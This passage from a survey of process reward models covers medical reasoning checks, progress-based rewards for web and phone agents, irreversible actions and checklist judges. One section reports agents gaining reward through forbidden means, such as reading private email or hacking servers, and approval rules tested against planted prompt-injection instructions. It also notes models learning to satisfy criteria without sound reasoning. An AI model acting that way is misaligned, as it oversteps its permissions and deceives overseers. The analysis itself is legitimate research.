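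| Missed safety check | Removing the check | 68.8 |
| Wrong medical fact | Replacing a correct fact | 67.2 |
| Missing prerequisite | Deleting a step that others need | 53.4 |

Two of the three weakest types are omissions. An omission can leave every remaining sentence true, so a judge has to know what a careful doctor would have included. Wang and colleagues had already encountered this problem in clinical notes and added completeness checks. Zheng and colleagues found that including solutions with missed safety checks in the training data raised detection of such errors by 20 points, but also raised the false alarm rate on error-free solutions by 1.6 points.

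Better error detection hardly improved the choice of answers. When the trained PRM picked the best of 64 solutions from each of three policies on two exam sets, it did worse than majority voting in five of the six comparisons. Using its scores to weight the vote helped in all six, but by 1.1 points at most. The errors in real solutions may differ from the inserted ones. A solution with a faulty step may also have the right answer, in which case a good step judge would reject it and lose a point on the exam.

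### Rewarding five stages of evidence-based medicine

Agreement with a document is a limited test, because a model can quote a guideline correctly and apply it to the wrong patient. Evidence-based medicine is an approach that teaches doctors to find research, judge its quality and combine it with what they know about the patient. In July 2026, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *FaithMed*, turned its five stages into step rewards for a model that can search medical texts:

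- Ask: turn the case into a clear clinical question.
- Acquire: search for relevant evidence.
- Appraise: judge whether the evidence is relevant and supports the claim.
- Apply: fit the evidence to the patient.
- Assess: review the reasoning and the final decision.

The researchers, at Carnegie Mellon and Stanford, worked with clinicians to write yes-or-no criteria for each stage. They began with 26 and used the marks from 300 sample runs to merge criteria that overlapped, rewrite those that rarely applied and drop those that nearly every run met or failed. A medical expert edited the 15 that remained.

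A step has to meet only the criteria for what it does. The opening step counts towards Ask, a search towards Acquire, a step that follows retrieved documents towards Appraise and Apply, and the final answer towards Assess. A small Google model marks the criteria, and training compares each step with others taken in a similar situation:

A_step = (step's score − average score in the group) / standard deviation of the group

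credit for a step = A_result + 0.05 · A_step

A_result compares the final answer with those of other attempts at the same question. Suppose four attempts begin with a search and score 0.8, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.4. The average is 0.5 and the standard deviation 0.17, so the best search has an A_step of 1.73, which adds 0.09 to its credit. If half the attempts at the question succeed, a correct answer has an A_result of 1. The final answer therefore affects the credit much more than the step scores do, unless all the attempts succeed or all fail. In that case, A_result is zero for every attempt, and the model can learn only from the step scores.

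The table shows the average accuracy on seven medical tests, in percent.

| Training | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|
| None, with search | 38.6 | 52.5 |
| Results only | 41.0 | 56.5 |
| Results, plus stage scores for the whole attempt | 41.5 | 56.8 |
| Results, plus stage scores for each step (FaithMed) | 47.8 | 61.2 |

The last two rows are good evidence for giving feedback on individual steps, since both use the clinicians' criteria. When every step gets the whole attempt's score, a careless conclusion lowers the credit for a good opening search.

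FaithMed's gains are uneven across tests. For the larger model, more than half of its lead over training on results alone comes from a test of medical calculations, where the score rose from 39.0% to 56.5%. On general health questions, the score fell from 66.1% to 63.5%. FaithMed's lead shrank to 1.1 points for the smaller model and 2.1 points for the larger when the researchers first trained both models on worked solutions from DeepSeek-R1, a much bigger model.

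Training also raised the larger model's scores for its reasoning, from 30.2 to 53.9 for Acquire and from 23.3 to 41.4 for Apply, but only from 9.0 to 19.1 for Assess. These scores use the same criteria as the training, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that a model may learn to satisfy such criteria while still making unsupported claims. Any system with written criteria has a similar risk, because the judge can reward reasoning that only appears careful.

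### When the evidence is disputed, out of date or about someone else

This view is most convincing where medicine has one settled answer, which it often lacks. A patient whose blood pressure is usually 134 over 84 has hypertension under the main American guideline, which sets the threshold at 130 over 80, but not under the European one, which sets it at 140 over 90. The step "This patient has hypertension" could therefore be labeled correct or incorrect, depending on which document the search returns.

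An example in the FaithMed paper shows the problem with outdated evidence. A 12-year-old has leprosy with four numb patches of skin. The trained model finds a text that separates mild disease, with up to five patches, from more extensive disease, and it recommends the two drugs listed for the mild form. An untrained model chooses the three-drug adult treatment for extensive disease, on the grounds that more antibiotics should cover more disease. The trained model clearly reasons better. But since 2018, the World Health Organization has recommended all three drugs for both forms, with a shorter course for the mild one. The trained model followed its evidence closely and arrived at the older treatment, while the untrained model's choice of drugs was closer to the current recommendation.

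Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the document collection Med-TIV searches may lack recent findings, rare diseases and regional guidelines. A judge that searches can use a newer collection without retraining, whereas labels based on an old guideline stay in the training data until someone replaces them. But the judge would still need the date and country of each document, and a way to determine which document applies to the patient.

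Guidelines can also fail to fit a patient. An older person with kidney disease and diabetes may fall under several guidelines, each written for a single illness, and a doctor may have good reason to depart from one of them. A judge that checks only for agreement would mark that departure as an error. FaithMed's Apply stage and the benchmark's category for ignored circumstances both address this concern, but they rely on a model or a physician to recognise when an exception is justified.

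Some medical work follows explicit rules. *Beyond Outcome Verification* describes rewards for assessing the risk of bias in medical studies (how far a study's design may have distorted its findings). Official criteria set out the decisions one by one, so a program can check each step without a language model. These rewards gave F1 scores up to 6.5% higher than rewarding the final assessment alone. The approach depends on experts having already agreed on the rules and written them down.

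### Disagreement among physicians

Physicians don't always agree on which steps are wrong. For 1,000 of the benchmark's candidate questions, another physician labelled the steps independently, and the two sets of labels matched on 84.7% of 5,763 steps (Cohen's κ = 0.69). These steps came from solutions based on expert explanations, and nobody measured agreement on model-written solutions.

When building the benchmark, the researchers accepted a physician's correction only if at least two of three language models supported it, and they discarded the 1,600 candidates whose corrections failed this vote. Some of those corrections were no doubt mistakes, but in other cases the physician may have known something the models didn't. A medical judge most needs human labels for those cases.

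The benchmark's scores suggest that its final labels are more consistent than medical opinion. The trained PRM's results imply that it matches those labels on about 88% of steps in the solutions with errors, slightly more often than one physician matched another. This is probably because the PRM learned patterns in the inserted errors and in the procedure that settled the labels, rather than because it is a better judge than a physician.

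Physicians still improved the data. When Zheng and colleagues trained the same PRM on labels that physicians had not reviewed, the share of faulty steps it caught fell by 6.6 percentage points, and its false alarm rate on error-free solutions rose from 2.1% to 5.6%. The researchers are also releasing the original annotations, the corrections and the models' votes, so that others can decide the labels by different rules or study where clinicians disagree. A PRM could then learn to predict the share of physicians who would accept a step, giving a score of 0.5 when they are evenly split.

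### Exam questions in place of patients

Med-PRM, Med-TIV, FaithMed and the PRM trained on MedPRMBench all learned mainly from exam-style questions. These questions supply the relevant findings, omit most irrelevant ones and have an official answer. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that FaithMed's tests simplify real care, which involves records built up over years, scans, physical examinations and the limits of a particular hospital. Yun and colleagues included open-ended diagnostic cases partly for this reason, but used simplified versions of them. Zheng and colleagues propose having physicians label mistakes that models make unprompted, which would show whether skill at finding inserted errors carries over to finding these mistakes.

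These experiments cover only half of the case for judging steps by evidence. They can show a right answer that rests on bad reasoning, but because none of them followed patients, they can't show a sound decision followed by a bad result, as with the doctor whose patient had an unforeseeable reaction.

Exams also leave out many of a doctor's everyday decisions. When a patient is tired and breathless, for example, the doctor has to choose whether to order a blood count, a chest X-ray or a heart scan first. A guideline may permit all three, but the best choice depends on what the doctor already knows and how much each test would narrow down the diagnosis.

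## The view that an agent's action is good if it brings the goal closer

An agent on a website often has several reasonable options, none of them simply correct. Suppose an agent is looking for a shop's returns policy. It opens "Delivery", finds nothing, presses "back" and opens "Help", which has a link to the policy. Opening "Delivery" was a poor guess, but it did no lasting harm. *AgentPRM* (Xi, Liao and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar example to argue that "correct" and "incorrect" describe an agent's actions poorly. A good action can also lead away from the goal for a while, as when an agent must leave a page to log in before commenting there.

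On this view, an action is good if it raises the chance of finishing the task.

### Value and advantage

Reinforcement learning has exact terms for this. For a given policy:

- V(s), the value of a state, is the chance that the policy finishes the task from state s.
- Q(s, a), the value of an action, is that chance if the policy takes action a in state s and then continues as usual.
- A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s) is the advantage of the action.

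V(s) is the average of Q(s, a) over the actions the policy might take, weighted by how often it takes them. An action therefore has a positive advantage if it is better than what the policy does on average in that state.

If an action always leads to the same next state, its advantage is the change in the chance of success:

| Action | Chance before | Chance after | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open "Delivery" | 0.5 | 0.3 | −0.2 |
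| Press "back" | 0.3 | 0.5 | +0.2 |
| Open "Help" | 0.5 | 0.8 | +0.3 |

The chance drops to 0.3 because this policy sometimes gets lost among the delivery pages. The advantages of the detour and the return cancel out, so the three advantages add up to 0.3, the total rise from 0.5 to 0.8. With a limit on clicks, the chance after "back" would be slightly below 0.5, so the detour and the return would add up to slightly less than zero.

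Soft rollout labels estimate Q, so they would give these actions 0.3, 0.5 and 0.8. Pressing "back" would get a middling label even though it was the right action. The advantage gives it credit for the recovery.

### Process advantage in mathematics

The idea of using advantages as step rewards for language models comes from work on mathematics. Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Rewarding Progress*, studied beam search, which extends several unfinished solutions at once and keeps only the most promising. In their example, a search that ranks by Q keeps a step that lowered the chance of success by 0.05 and drops one that raised it by 0.20, because the worse step started from a stronger position. They proposed to reward both:

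reward = Q(policy) + α · A(prover)

The prover is a second policy that attempts to finish the solution before and after each step, and α sets the weight given to progress. Setlur and colleagues show that using the policy's own advantages in reinforcement learning would add nothing, because training on results already compares each action with the policy's average. A very weak or very strong prover can't distinguish a useful step from one that only restates the question, because it fails or succeeds regardless of the step.

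One way to make a stronger prover is to give the policy K attempts and keep a correct one if there is any:

prover's chance = 1 − (1 − policy's chance)^K

| Policy's chance before and after a step | Progress for the policy | Progress with K = 4 | Progress with K = 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 → 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.11 | 0.33 |
| 0.30 → 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.00 |

The best prover therefore depends on how good the policy is. In experiments with Google's Gemma models of 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters, K = 4 worked best for search and was 8% to 10% more accurate than choosing among complete solutions with an ORM. In reinforcement learning, progress rewards beat outcome rewards by over 7% for the two smaller models.

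### Two frameworks called AgentPRM

*Process Reward Models for LLM Agents* (Choudhury, February 2025) introduced the first AgentPRM, which learns Q and has no separate term for progress. The paper tested it on ALFWorld, a text game in which an agent does household tasks such as heating a mug and putting it in a cabinet. In each round, the policy plays 10,000 games. The label for an action in a given state is the average result of the games in which the policy took that action in that state, with later successes counting for less. The PRM learns to predict these labels, and the policy then learns to choose actions that the PRM scores highly.

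After three rounds, a policy with 3 billion parameters improved from 64.9% to 88.1% on unfamiliar games. It reached 91.0% when the PRM chose among 16 proposed actions at every turn. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which had no training on the game, scored 76.1%.

Choudhury also trained a PRM on comparisons between actions from the same state, which is closer to learning advantages. It did about as well as the original. Choudhury found this surprising and suggested it was because too few states came up more than once. But V(s) is the same for every action in a state, so subtracting it from Q can't change their order. The difference between Q and the advantage matters when a search compares actions from different states.

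Xi and colleagues, at Fudan University and Ant Group, published the second AgentPRM in November 2025. They call Q "promise" and the advantage "progress", and train the PRM on both. If Mₜ is the PRM's score after action t and Qₜ is the label, the penalty is:

½ (Mₜ − Qₜ)² + β [(Mₜ − Mₜ₋₁) − (Qₜ − Qₜ₋₁)]²

They set β to 1. Suppose the labels for "Delivery" and "back" are 0.3 and 0.5. A PRM that predicts 0.4 and 0.6 is off by 0.1 on both but gets the progress right, so its penalty for "back" is 0.005. One that predicts 0.4 for both is off by just as much but misses the increase, so its penalty is 0.045. The progress term affects only training, and the trained PRM still gives each action a single score, its estimate of Q.

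### Labels from successive predictions

Xi and colleagues avoid rollouts from every step. They collect 16 ordinary attempts per task and label the steps by temporal-difference learning, which uses the PRM's own later predictions. Leaving out a discount for later rewards, the label is:

Qₜ = Mₜ₋₁ + dₜ + λ dₜ₊₁ + λ² dₜ₊₂ + …

Here dₜ = Mₜ − Mₜ₋₁ is the change in the prediction, and the real result replaces the prediction after the last action. The label would be the PRM's current prediction if λ were 0 and the final result if λ were 1. Xi and colleagues set λ to 0.95.

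Suppose that in the returns example the PRM predicts 0.5 at the start and then 0.3, 0.5 and 0.8 after the three actions, and that one more click decides the result. The label for opening "Delivery" is 0.93 if the attempt succeeds and 0.07 if it fails. Each label is close to the final result and gives little information about the action itself. But if three in ten such attempts succeed, the labels average 0.33, close to the true chance of 0.3.

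The three test tasks were WebShop, a simulated store with 1.18 million products; BabyAI, in which an agent moves objects around a grid; and TextCraft, in which it makes items from the game Minecraft. The table gives results for Qwen2.5-3B in percent. The searches kept eight partial attempts at a time and tried eight actions from each.

| Method | WebShop | BabyAI | TextCraft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on its own successes, one attempt | 48.0 | 64.5 | 36.0 |
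| Search with an ORM | 57.0 | 83.7 | 43.3 |
| Search with a PRM that learns only promise | 54.5 | 89.1 | 44.3 |
| Search with AgentPRM | 76.0 | 89.8 | 56.7 |

AgentPRM's lead is large on two tasks and negligible on BabyAI. The PRM that learned only promise was trained on crude labels, since every step received the result of its whole attempt. A PRM trained on rollout labels scored much higher on WebShop (70.5%) but slightly lower on BabyAI (88.3%). Removing the progress term lowered AgentPRM's scores, so the term helps, but better labels probably explain much of the lead on WebShop.

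Collecting labels with rollouts took 1.9 times as many tokens as AgentPRM's method on WebShop and 2.8 times as many on BabyAI. The "8×" in the abstract is a separate reduction, from using the finished PRM. When AgentPRM picks the best attempt, the policy needs about an eighth as many attempts to match its results with the other reward models.

The searches also relied on simulators. To try eight actions from each of eight states, a program needs many copies of the shop. The formula for progress also assumes that an action always has the same effect. Choudhury had ruled out beam search for agents because actions in a real environment have uncertain effects. Xi and colleagues also trained policies with their PRM, but they rewarded each attempt only with the PRM's score for the last step, so this experiment doesn't show whether rewarding individual actions helps.

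### Merging the states of different attempts

Live websites limit how often a program can visit and may require a login. *TGPO* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), a project at Alibaba and East China Normal University, therefore trained web agents on saved attempts. One task was to search for Coca-Cola, sort the results by price and put the first item in the basket. Two attempts might both include a click on "sort", but only one might succeed. If each click is labelled good or bad according to whether its attempt succeeded, the same click in the same state gets both labels. Such conflicts affected 38.7% of the labels in one dataset and 27.0% in another.

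Chen and colleagues remove these conflicts by joining the attempts into a tree. They merge two states if the web addresses match after standardisation and either the agent has taken the same effective actions since the address changed or the screenshots are identical. The tree shows how many steps each state is from the goal, which gives a reward for progress:

R_subgoal = shortest possible path / (steps taken so far + fewest steps remaining)

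Suppose the shortest path has five steps. An agent takes one useful step, opens a wrong page and presses "back". It has taken three steps and has four left, so the reward is 5/(3 + 4) = 5/7, or about 0.71. Without the detour, the reward would be 5/5 = 1.

The total reward adds three other terms:

R = R_acc + R_format + R_red + α · R_subgoal

R_acc is 1 if the action had its expected effect on the page, and R_format is 1 if the command was valid. R_red is −1 if the agent has returned to an earlier state and 0 otherwise. The weight α lies between 2 and 5.

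The penalty for cycles discourages an agent from revisiting pages in a loop, but it can also penalize pressing "back". If the penalty applies to the click that closes the loop, then with α = 2, pressing "back" in the example earns 1 + 1 − 1 + 2 · 5/7 = 2.43. Following another link one page further from the goal leaves the agent six steps away and earns 1 + 1 + 2 · 5/9 = 3.11. The wrong click still earns more when α = 5. The advantage formula would rank "back" higher.

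At each state, training makes the action with the higher total reward more likely than one with a lower reward, and gives more weight to pairs of actions whose rewards differ more. DPO is a method for learning from such pairs without the extra weights. The table shows success rates in percent on 300 tasks from 136 websites and on 50 shopping tasks from Taobao.

| Training | 300 web tasks, Qwen3-14B | 50 shopping tasks, Qwen2.5-VL-72B |
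|---|---|---|
| None | 26.8 | 36.7 |
| Imitation of examples | 31.8 | 70.3 |
| KTO with the result as every step's label | 27.1 | 72.9 |
| KTO with labels from the tree | 34.4 | 77.6 |
| DPO with labels from the tree | 34.0 | 72.1 |
| Full method | 38.4 | 78.6 |

With KTO, labels from the tree added 7.3 points on the web tasks and 4.7 on the shopping tasks. The full method added another 4.0 points on the web tasks and 1.0 on the shopping tasks, though the shopping gain is only half a task out of 50. Redundant steps on the shopping tasks also fell from 4.95 to 0.97 per attempt.

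### Milestones for agents that operate screens

Progress can also mean the share of a task that an agent has completed. This measure doesn't depend on what a policy would do next. *ProgRM* (2025), from Shanghai Jiao Tong University, uses it to train agents that operate phone apps:

reward = progress now − progress k steps earlier

With k = 1, an action's reward is the progress it adds. Progress labels come from the steps that successful attempts share. For example, an agent that has to bookmark an article might succeed once with search, type, scroll, open and bookmark, and again with search, type, open, zoom and bookmark. The longest sequence of actions that appears in both, in the same order, is search, type, open and bookmark. These four steps get progress labels of 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. Scrolling keeps the previous step's label of 0.5, so its reward is zero. A failed attempt that stops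 after typing still has a progress of 0.5.

On 150 test tasks in the WikiHow app, a 7-billion-parameter policy solved 58.7% after training with an ORM and 59.3% with these progress labels, a difference of one task. When the labels came from milestones built into the benchmark, it solved 62.0%, and longer training raised this to 67.3%. The automatic method found key steps less accurately than the benchmark's designers. The PRM with automatic labels also sometimes gave high scores to agents that completed most of the steps but gave an article a thumbs-down when the task was to give it a thumbs-up.

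In *Adaptive Milestone Reward for GUI Agents*, Zheng, Mo and colleagues (2026) have a language model write milestones from a successful attempt and revise them when the policy finds a better route, such as using the search bar instead of scrolling. A program compares descriptions of the agent's actions with the next milestone.

In successful attempts, only actions that reach a milestone receive a milestone reward. In failed attempts, every action receives a reward equal to the fraction of milestones the attempt reached, and actions that reached a milestone receive a bonus. If a failed attempt reaches two of four milestones, each of its actions therefore receives at least 0.5, including useless ones. The weight of all these rewards gradually decreases during training so that the final result matters more in later stages.

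| Reward | AndroidWorld, 3 billion parameters | AndroidWorld, 7 billion | MobileMiniWob++, 7 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 18.1 | 32.8 | 57.6 |
| Final result | 26.7 | 39.7 | 51.1 |
| Step scores from a model | 27.5 | 36.2 | 58.8 |
| Milestones | 31.0 | 44.0 | 61.1 |

The improvement of over 10 points reported in the paper's abstract is relative to the untrained policies. On AndroidWorld, training with milestones beat training on final results by 4.3 points for both model sizes. Zheng and colleagues emphasise the hard tasks, but there are only 21 of them. The policy trained with milestones completed four (19.0%), the untrained policy three (14.3%) and the policy trained on final results two (9.5%).

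More recent systems use a model to judge each action. *PRO-CUA* (2026) uses the model to check whether a proposed action fits what is on the screen, avoids repetition and advances the task. This method needs no reference solution, so it doesn't penalise a valid alternative route. *Adaptive-Group Process Rewards for GUI Agents* (2026) scores how well the agent carried out an action separately from what the action contributed. For example, an accurate click on thumbs-down would pass on execution but should fail on contribution.

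### What it takes to measure progress

Rollouts need an environment that can return to an earlier state. *ProgRM* points out that phone simulators often can't do this quickly, so it compares finished attempts instead. Merging states also avoids resets, but it works only if several attempts pass through the same state. On a live site, a changed advertisement can make two screenshots of the same page differ.

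A trained PRM removes part of this burden. Choudhury's PRM takes a text history and a proposed action as input, so it can rank actions without anyone carrying them out. This means the policy can be trained on situations from an expert's games. When half the training situations came from these games, the success rate after the first round rose from 73.9% to 82%.

Like rollout labels, value and advantage depend on the policy. A page of advanced search filters might raise a capable agent's chance of success from 0.5 to 0.9 but confuse a weaker agent and lower its chance to 0.2. Milestones don't depend on the policy in this way, but they favour the routes that earlier attempts took.

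Most of these methods also need a goal that a program can check. *OSReward* (2026) notes that the usual test environments rely on a hand-written checker for each task, and that many real tasks have no checkable outcome. Choudhury instead trains a PRM to tell an expert's actions from the policy's own, without using results. With 10,000 expert demonstrations, the policy reached 86.6% on ALFWorld, compared with 63.4% for one that only imitated the expert. People can also mark progress themselves. *OSWorld-Pro* (2026) contains over 67,000 human step annotations on more than 2,800 subgoals in computer tasks.

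### Actions that cannot be undone

Pressing "back" after placing an order reopens the order form but doesn't cancel the order. *Designing for Doubt* (2026) lists deleting records, submitting forms, sending messages and making payments as actions whose effects can persist whatever the agent does next.

The value formula counts such damage only if it affects the goal. Suppose an agent buys a train ticket for the wrong day and then buys the right one. If the final check tests only for the right ticket, the wrong purchase barely lowers the chance of success, although the customer has paid twice. A check that also covered extra purchases would fail the attempt, but someone would have to anticipate every such side effect. An agent also has to make payments to learn from experience that they are final, so it has to be trained in a simulator.

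Reversibility therefore needs its own measure. According to *POLAR* (2026), earlier work in reinforcement learning treated it as a matter of degree and trained models to estimate it, for example by learning how reliably an agent can return to its starting state. *Revisable by Design* (2026) sorts actions into four classes: those that change nothing, those an agent can undo exactly, those it can only compensate for, and those that are permanent. It argues that a better model can't remove the losses from reversing course after the last two kinds of action, and that only different tools can, such as a booking system that holds a seat before taking payment.

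*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sets three conditions for exact restoration: there is a full record of the earlier state, the agent can restore it without another person's help, and no outsider has seen or acted on the change. Even then, restoring an old copy of a file can erase a colleague's later edits. Waghmare and Sufi labelled 536 tools that agents can call. They classed 62% as read-only, where the "back" example applies well, and put 21% in the least recoverable class. These labels are drafts, and when Sufi reviewed 148 of them with an AI system's help, only 75 stayed the same.

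### Progress by forbidden means

An action can also bring the goal closer even if it isn't allowed. Suppose an agent needs a customer's address and could look in the order system or open a colleague's private email. If the email is more likely to contain the address, opening it has the larger advantage. *OSWorld-Pro* raises the same concern about capable agents and cites a 2026 security incident in which OpenAI's agents hacked third-party servers. Under the formula, breaking into a server has a positive advantage if it makes success more likely.

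Checking for reversibility doesn't solve this, because reading the email leaves nothing to undo. Waghmare and Sufi therefore keep reversibility separate from permission and severity of harm. An agent could use progress to rank its options and a separate rule to decide when to ask a person first. Waghmare and Sufi applied such a rule to recorded runs of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, some of which contained planted instructions meant to misuse the agent. In 29 runs where the attack succeeded and they could identify the harmful action, the rule would have required approval before that action every time. A simpler rule that requires approval before any change would have caught 18. The stricter rule would have interrupted harmless runs about 1.6 times each, nearly the same rate as the simpler one. But all 11 additional catches depended on treating reading a web page as a possible leak.

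## The view that steps should be judged against written criteria

Some work has no result that a program can check, and some results arrive too late to be useful. No unit test covers answering an angry customer's letter or planning a trip for six people, and the customer may not say for weeks whether the answer satisfied her. On this view, someone has to write down what good work looks like, and a judge has to compare each step with that description, as FaithMed's judge does with criteria from clinicians.

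Written criteria can also cover things that a good result doesn't guarantee, such as whether an agent checked its work or stayed within its instructions.

### A checklist for each web task

Kim, Chae and colleagues (2025), in *WEB-SHEPHERD*, built a PRM for web agents around checklists. The researchers, at Yonsei University and Carnegie Mellon, argue that a web agent needs a judgement before each action, because it can't buy eight non-refundable plane tickets and keep the best one. Their PRM, Web-Shepherd, works in two stages:

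1. It reads the user's instruction and writes a checklist of subgoals, typically three to five.
2. For each action the agent proposes, it reads the current page, writes a comment, and marks every item "Yes", "In Progress" or "No".

The score uses the probabilities that the model gives to these marks, averaged over the L items on the checklist:

score = (1/L) · Σ [ P(Yes) + 0.5 · P(In Progress) ]

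Web-Shepherd writes five comments for each action and averages their scores. Suppose a user wants an agent to add a blue rain jacket in size M to the basket, and the agent has just searched for rain jackets. It could now set the size filter or open the first jacket on the page, whatever its size and colour.

| Checklist item | Set the size filter | Open the first jacket |
|---|---|---|
| Search for rain jackets | 1.0 | 1.0 |
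| Filter the results | 0.5 | 0.0 |
| Open a suitable jacket | 0.0 | 0.2 |
| Add it to the basket | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Score | 0.38 | 0.30 |

Kim and colleagues deliberately kept the checklist items coarse. The checklist has one item for filtering instead of one for each filter, so an agent that sets the colour first gets the same credit as one that sets the size first.

For training data, annotators wrote 851 tasks for 50 websites and carried them out. GPT-4o then wrote a checklist for each task from the instruction and the annotator's actions. Other models proposed alternatives to the annotators' 9,473 actions, and rules removed any that might also work, such as typing into a search box without clicking on it first. This left 30,960 wrong actions. The abstract's figure of 40,000 "preference pairs" seems to count right and wrong actions together, since there are only about 31,000 pairs.

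### Ranking the right action first

Kim and colleagues also released WebRewardBench, a test of how well a judge ranks actions. It has 776 steps from 220 tasks, each with one right action and four wrong ones, and three measures:

- Mean reciprocal rank is the average of 1 divided by the right action's rank.
- Step accuracy is the share of steps at which the right action ranks first.
- Trajectory accuracy is the share of tasks in which the right action ranks first at every step.

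If a judge ranks the right action first, second and first in a three-step task, its mean reciprocal rank is (1 + ½ + 1)/3 = 0.83 and its step accuracy is 67%, but its trajectory accuracy is zero. Guessing would give a mean reciprocal rank of about 0.46 and a step accuracy of 20%.

The table shows results on the part of the benchmark that uses WebArena, a set of simulated websites that Web-Shepherd had not been trained on. A reference checklist is one that comes with the benchmark.

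| Judge | Checklist | Mean reciprocal rank | Step accuracy (%) | Trajectory accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | None | 0.34 | 5.8 | 5 |
| GPT-4o-mini | Reference | 0.60 | 39.1 | 15 |
| GPT-4o | None | 0.59 | 37.7 | 15 |
| GPT-4o | Its own | 0.55 | 34.8 | 5 |
| GPT-4o | Reference | 0.70 | 53.6 | 15 |
| Web-Shepherd, 8 billion parameters | Its own | 0.97 | 94.2 | 80 |
| Web-Shepherd, 8 billion parameters | Reference | 0.98 | 95.7 | 85 |

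A good checklist helped both general models, but GPT-4o gained nothing here from a checklist it wrote itself. Training made a much larger difference. The trajectory figures come from only 20 tasks, so the 85% and 5% in the paper's introduction represent 17 tasks and one task. The 5% is GPT-4o-mini's score without a checklist. Its step accuracy in that setting is well below chance, perhaps because it produced some of the wrong actions itself.

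A more practical test is whether the judge helps an agent finish its tasks. On the 165 tasks in WebArena-lite, the agent proposed five actions at every step and carried out the one the judge scored highest. The table gives the percentage of tasks completed.

| Judge | Agent: GPT-4o-mini | Agent: GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| None | 23.6 | 31.5 |
| GPT-4o-mini with a checklist | 24.2 | 26.7 |
| Web-Shepherd, 3 billion parameters | 32.1 | 37.0 |
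| Web-Shepherd, 8 billion parameters | 34.5 | 39.4 |

The larger Web-Shepherd model helped GPT-4o-mini complete 18 more tasks. It cost about a tenth as much as using GPT-4o-mini as the judge and about a hundredth as much as using GPT-4o. When GPT-4o-mini judged its own actions without a checklist, it completed only 15.8% of the tasks, fewer than with no judge, so a poor judge can reduce performance.

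Some of Web-Shepherd's mistakes came from the checklist, which sometimes included an item that no action could complete because it required a filter the website didn't have. Web-Shepherd also gave low scores to scrolling when the information was just below the visible part of the page.

### Criteria written for the page in view

On one of the simulated sites, a copy of the software-development site GitLab, GPT-4o completed 18 of 32 tasks on its own but only 15 with help from the larger Web-Shepherd judge. Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026) suggest in *WebArbiter* that this is because GitLab often has several routes to the same function, and a checklist written in advance can favour the wrong one.

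In one of their cases, the agent had to create a milestone (a dated target for a project). Milestones are under "Issues", but Web-Shepherd's checklist included finding the option under "Project information", so it marked a click on "Project information" as progress and a click on "Issues" as no progress. In another case, the agent had to find a particular merge request (a proposal to add code to a project). The checklist had an item for reviewing the request's content, so Web-Shepherd rated opening an unrelated merge request above searching for the right one.

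Zhang and colleagues, mostly at LMU Munich, trained WebArbiter to write new criteria at every step. It compares two proposed actions as follows:

1. It summarises the current page and what the agent has done so far.
2. It writes criteria for this decision, with a weight for each.
3. It compares both actions with the criteria and names the better one.

A knockout tournament picks the winner from five proposed actions. WebArbiter first learned from comparisons written by OpenAI's o3 model. It was then trained by reinforcement learning, with a reward of 1 for choosing the right action and −1 for the wrong one. The weights probably aren't used in a calculation, since they add up to 90% in one published example and 110% in another.

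Zhang and colleagues built a second benchmark, WebPRMBench, with 1,150 steps from four sources. The table shows how often, in percent, each judge preferred the right action to all four wrong ones. Web-Shepherd and WebArbiter were both trained on actions from websites used in Mind2Web.

| Judge | Mind2Web | WebArena | AssistantBench | WorkArena | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web-Shepherd, 8 billion parameters | 73.7 | 43.9 | 30.0 | 25.5 | 43.3 |
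| GPT-5 | 62.4 | 71.6 | 63.3 | 64.6 | 65.5 |
| WebArbiter trained without criteria | 94.3 | 41.5 | 40.2 | 44.6 | 55.2 |
| WebArbiter, 7 billion parameters | 89.5 | 68.7 | 70.0 | 70.2 | 74.6 |

The version trained to give reasons without first writing criteria was the best judge on Mind2Web but did far worse on the other three. This is the best evidence here for written criteria, which seem to help a judge on sites unlike those it trained on.

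Web-Shepherd scored 94.2% on its own benchmark but only 43.9% on WebArena, even though both tests required it to rank one right action above four wrong ones. Zhang and colleagues took their wrong actions from a wider range of models, some of them stronger, which may explain part of the gap. Even so, a high score on one of these benchmarks does not reliably predict a high score on another.

GPT-4o completed 47.0% of WebArena-lite tasks with WebArbiter and 40.7% with Web-Shepherd, with each type of site weighted equally. Zhang and colleagues copied Web-Shepherd's results from the earlier paper, and the two sets of runs don't seem to cover the same tasks. The percentages fit 72 successes in 155 tasks for WebArbiter and 65 in 165 for Web-Shepherd. If the ten tasks missing from WebArbiter's runs were hard, the real difference is smaller.

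### When repeated checks agree on a mistake

A judge that writes its own criteria can also benefit more from repeated evaluations. WebArbiter's accuracy rises as the number of separate evaluations increases, up to 32. In principle, a developer could label steps this way when nobody knows the right answer, by keeping only the labels on which most evaluations agree.

Taking the majority of repeated checks works well if their mistakes are independent. If each check is right 80% of the time, the majority of five is right about 94% of the time. But if the judge always labels the same 80% of pages correctly and the other 20% incorrectly, all five checks agree on every page. The majority is then still right only 80% of the time, and keeping only unanimous labels removes none of the mistakes.

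Two of WebArbiter's failures look like mistakes of this second kind. In one, a user wanted to see her to-do list, and the agent could click on the link or hover over it. WebArbiter gave its largest weight, 40%, to correctness and safety, and chose hovering because it would keep the agent's options open, but hovering did nothing. WebArbiter reads pages as text, and the text doesn't record what happens when a pointer hovers over a link, so reading it five more times would add no evidence.

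In the other case, an agent had to change the user's status. It described its action as opening "Set status" but gave the number of a different element, 6780 instead of 6678. WebArbiter had written a criterion that the action should refer to the correct element, but it approved the action because the description fitted the task. It had not compared the number with the page, which a few lines of code could have done.

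Agreement can correct a judge's random errors, but correcting a shared mistake requires evidence from outside the judge, such as a screenshot or the result of a click. Web-Shepherd and WebArbiter both had some outside evidence in training, because the right actions came from tasks that people had carried out. Their success is therefore weaker evidence about fields where nobody has demonstrated good work.

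### Criteria for software agents

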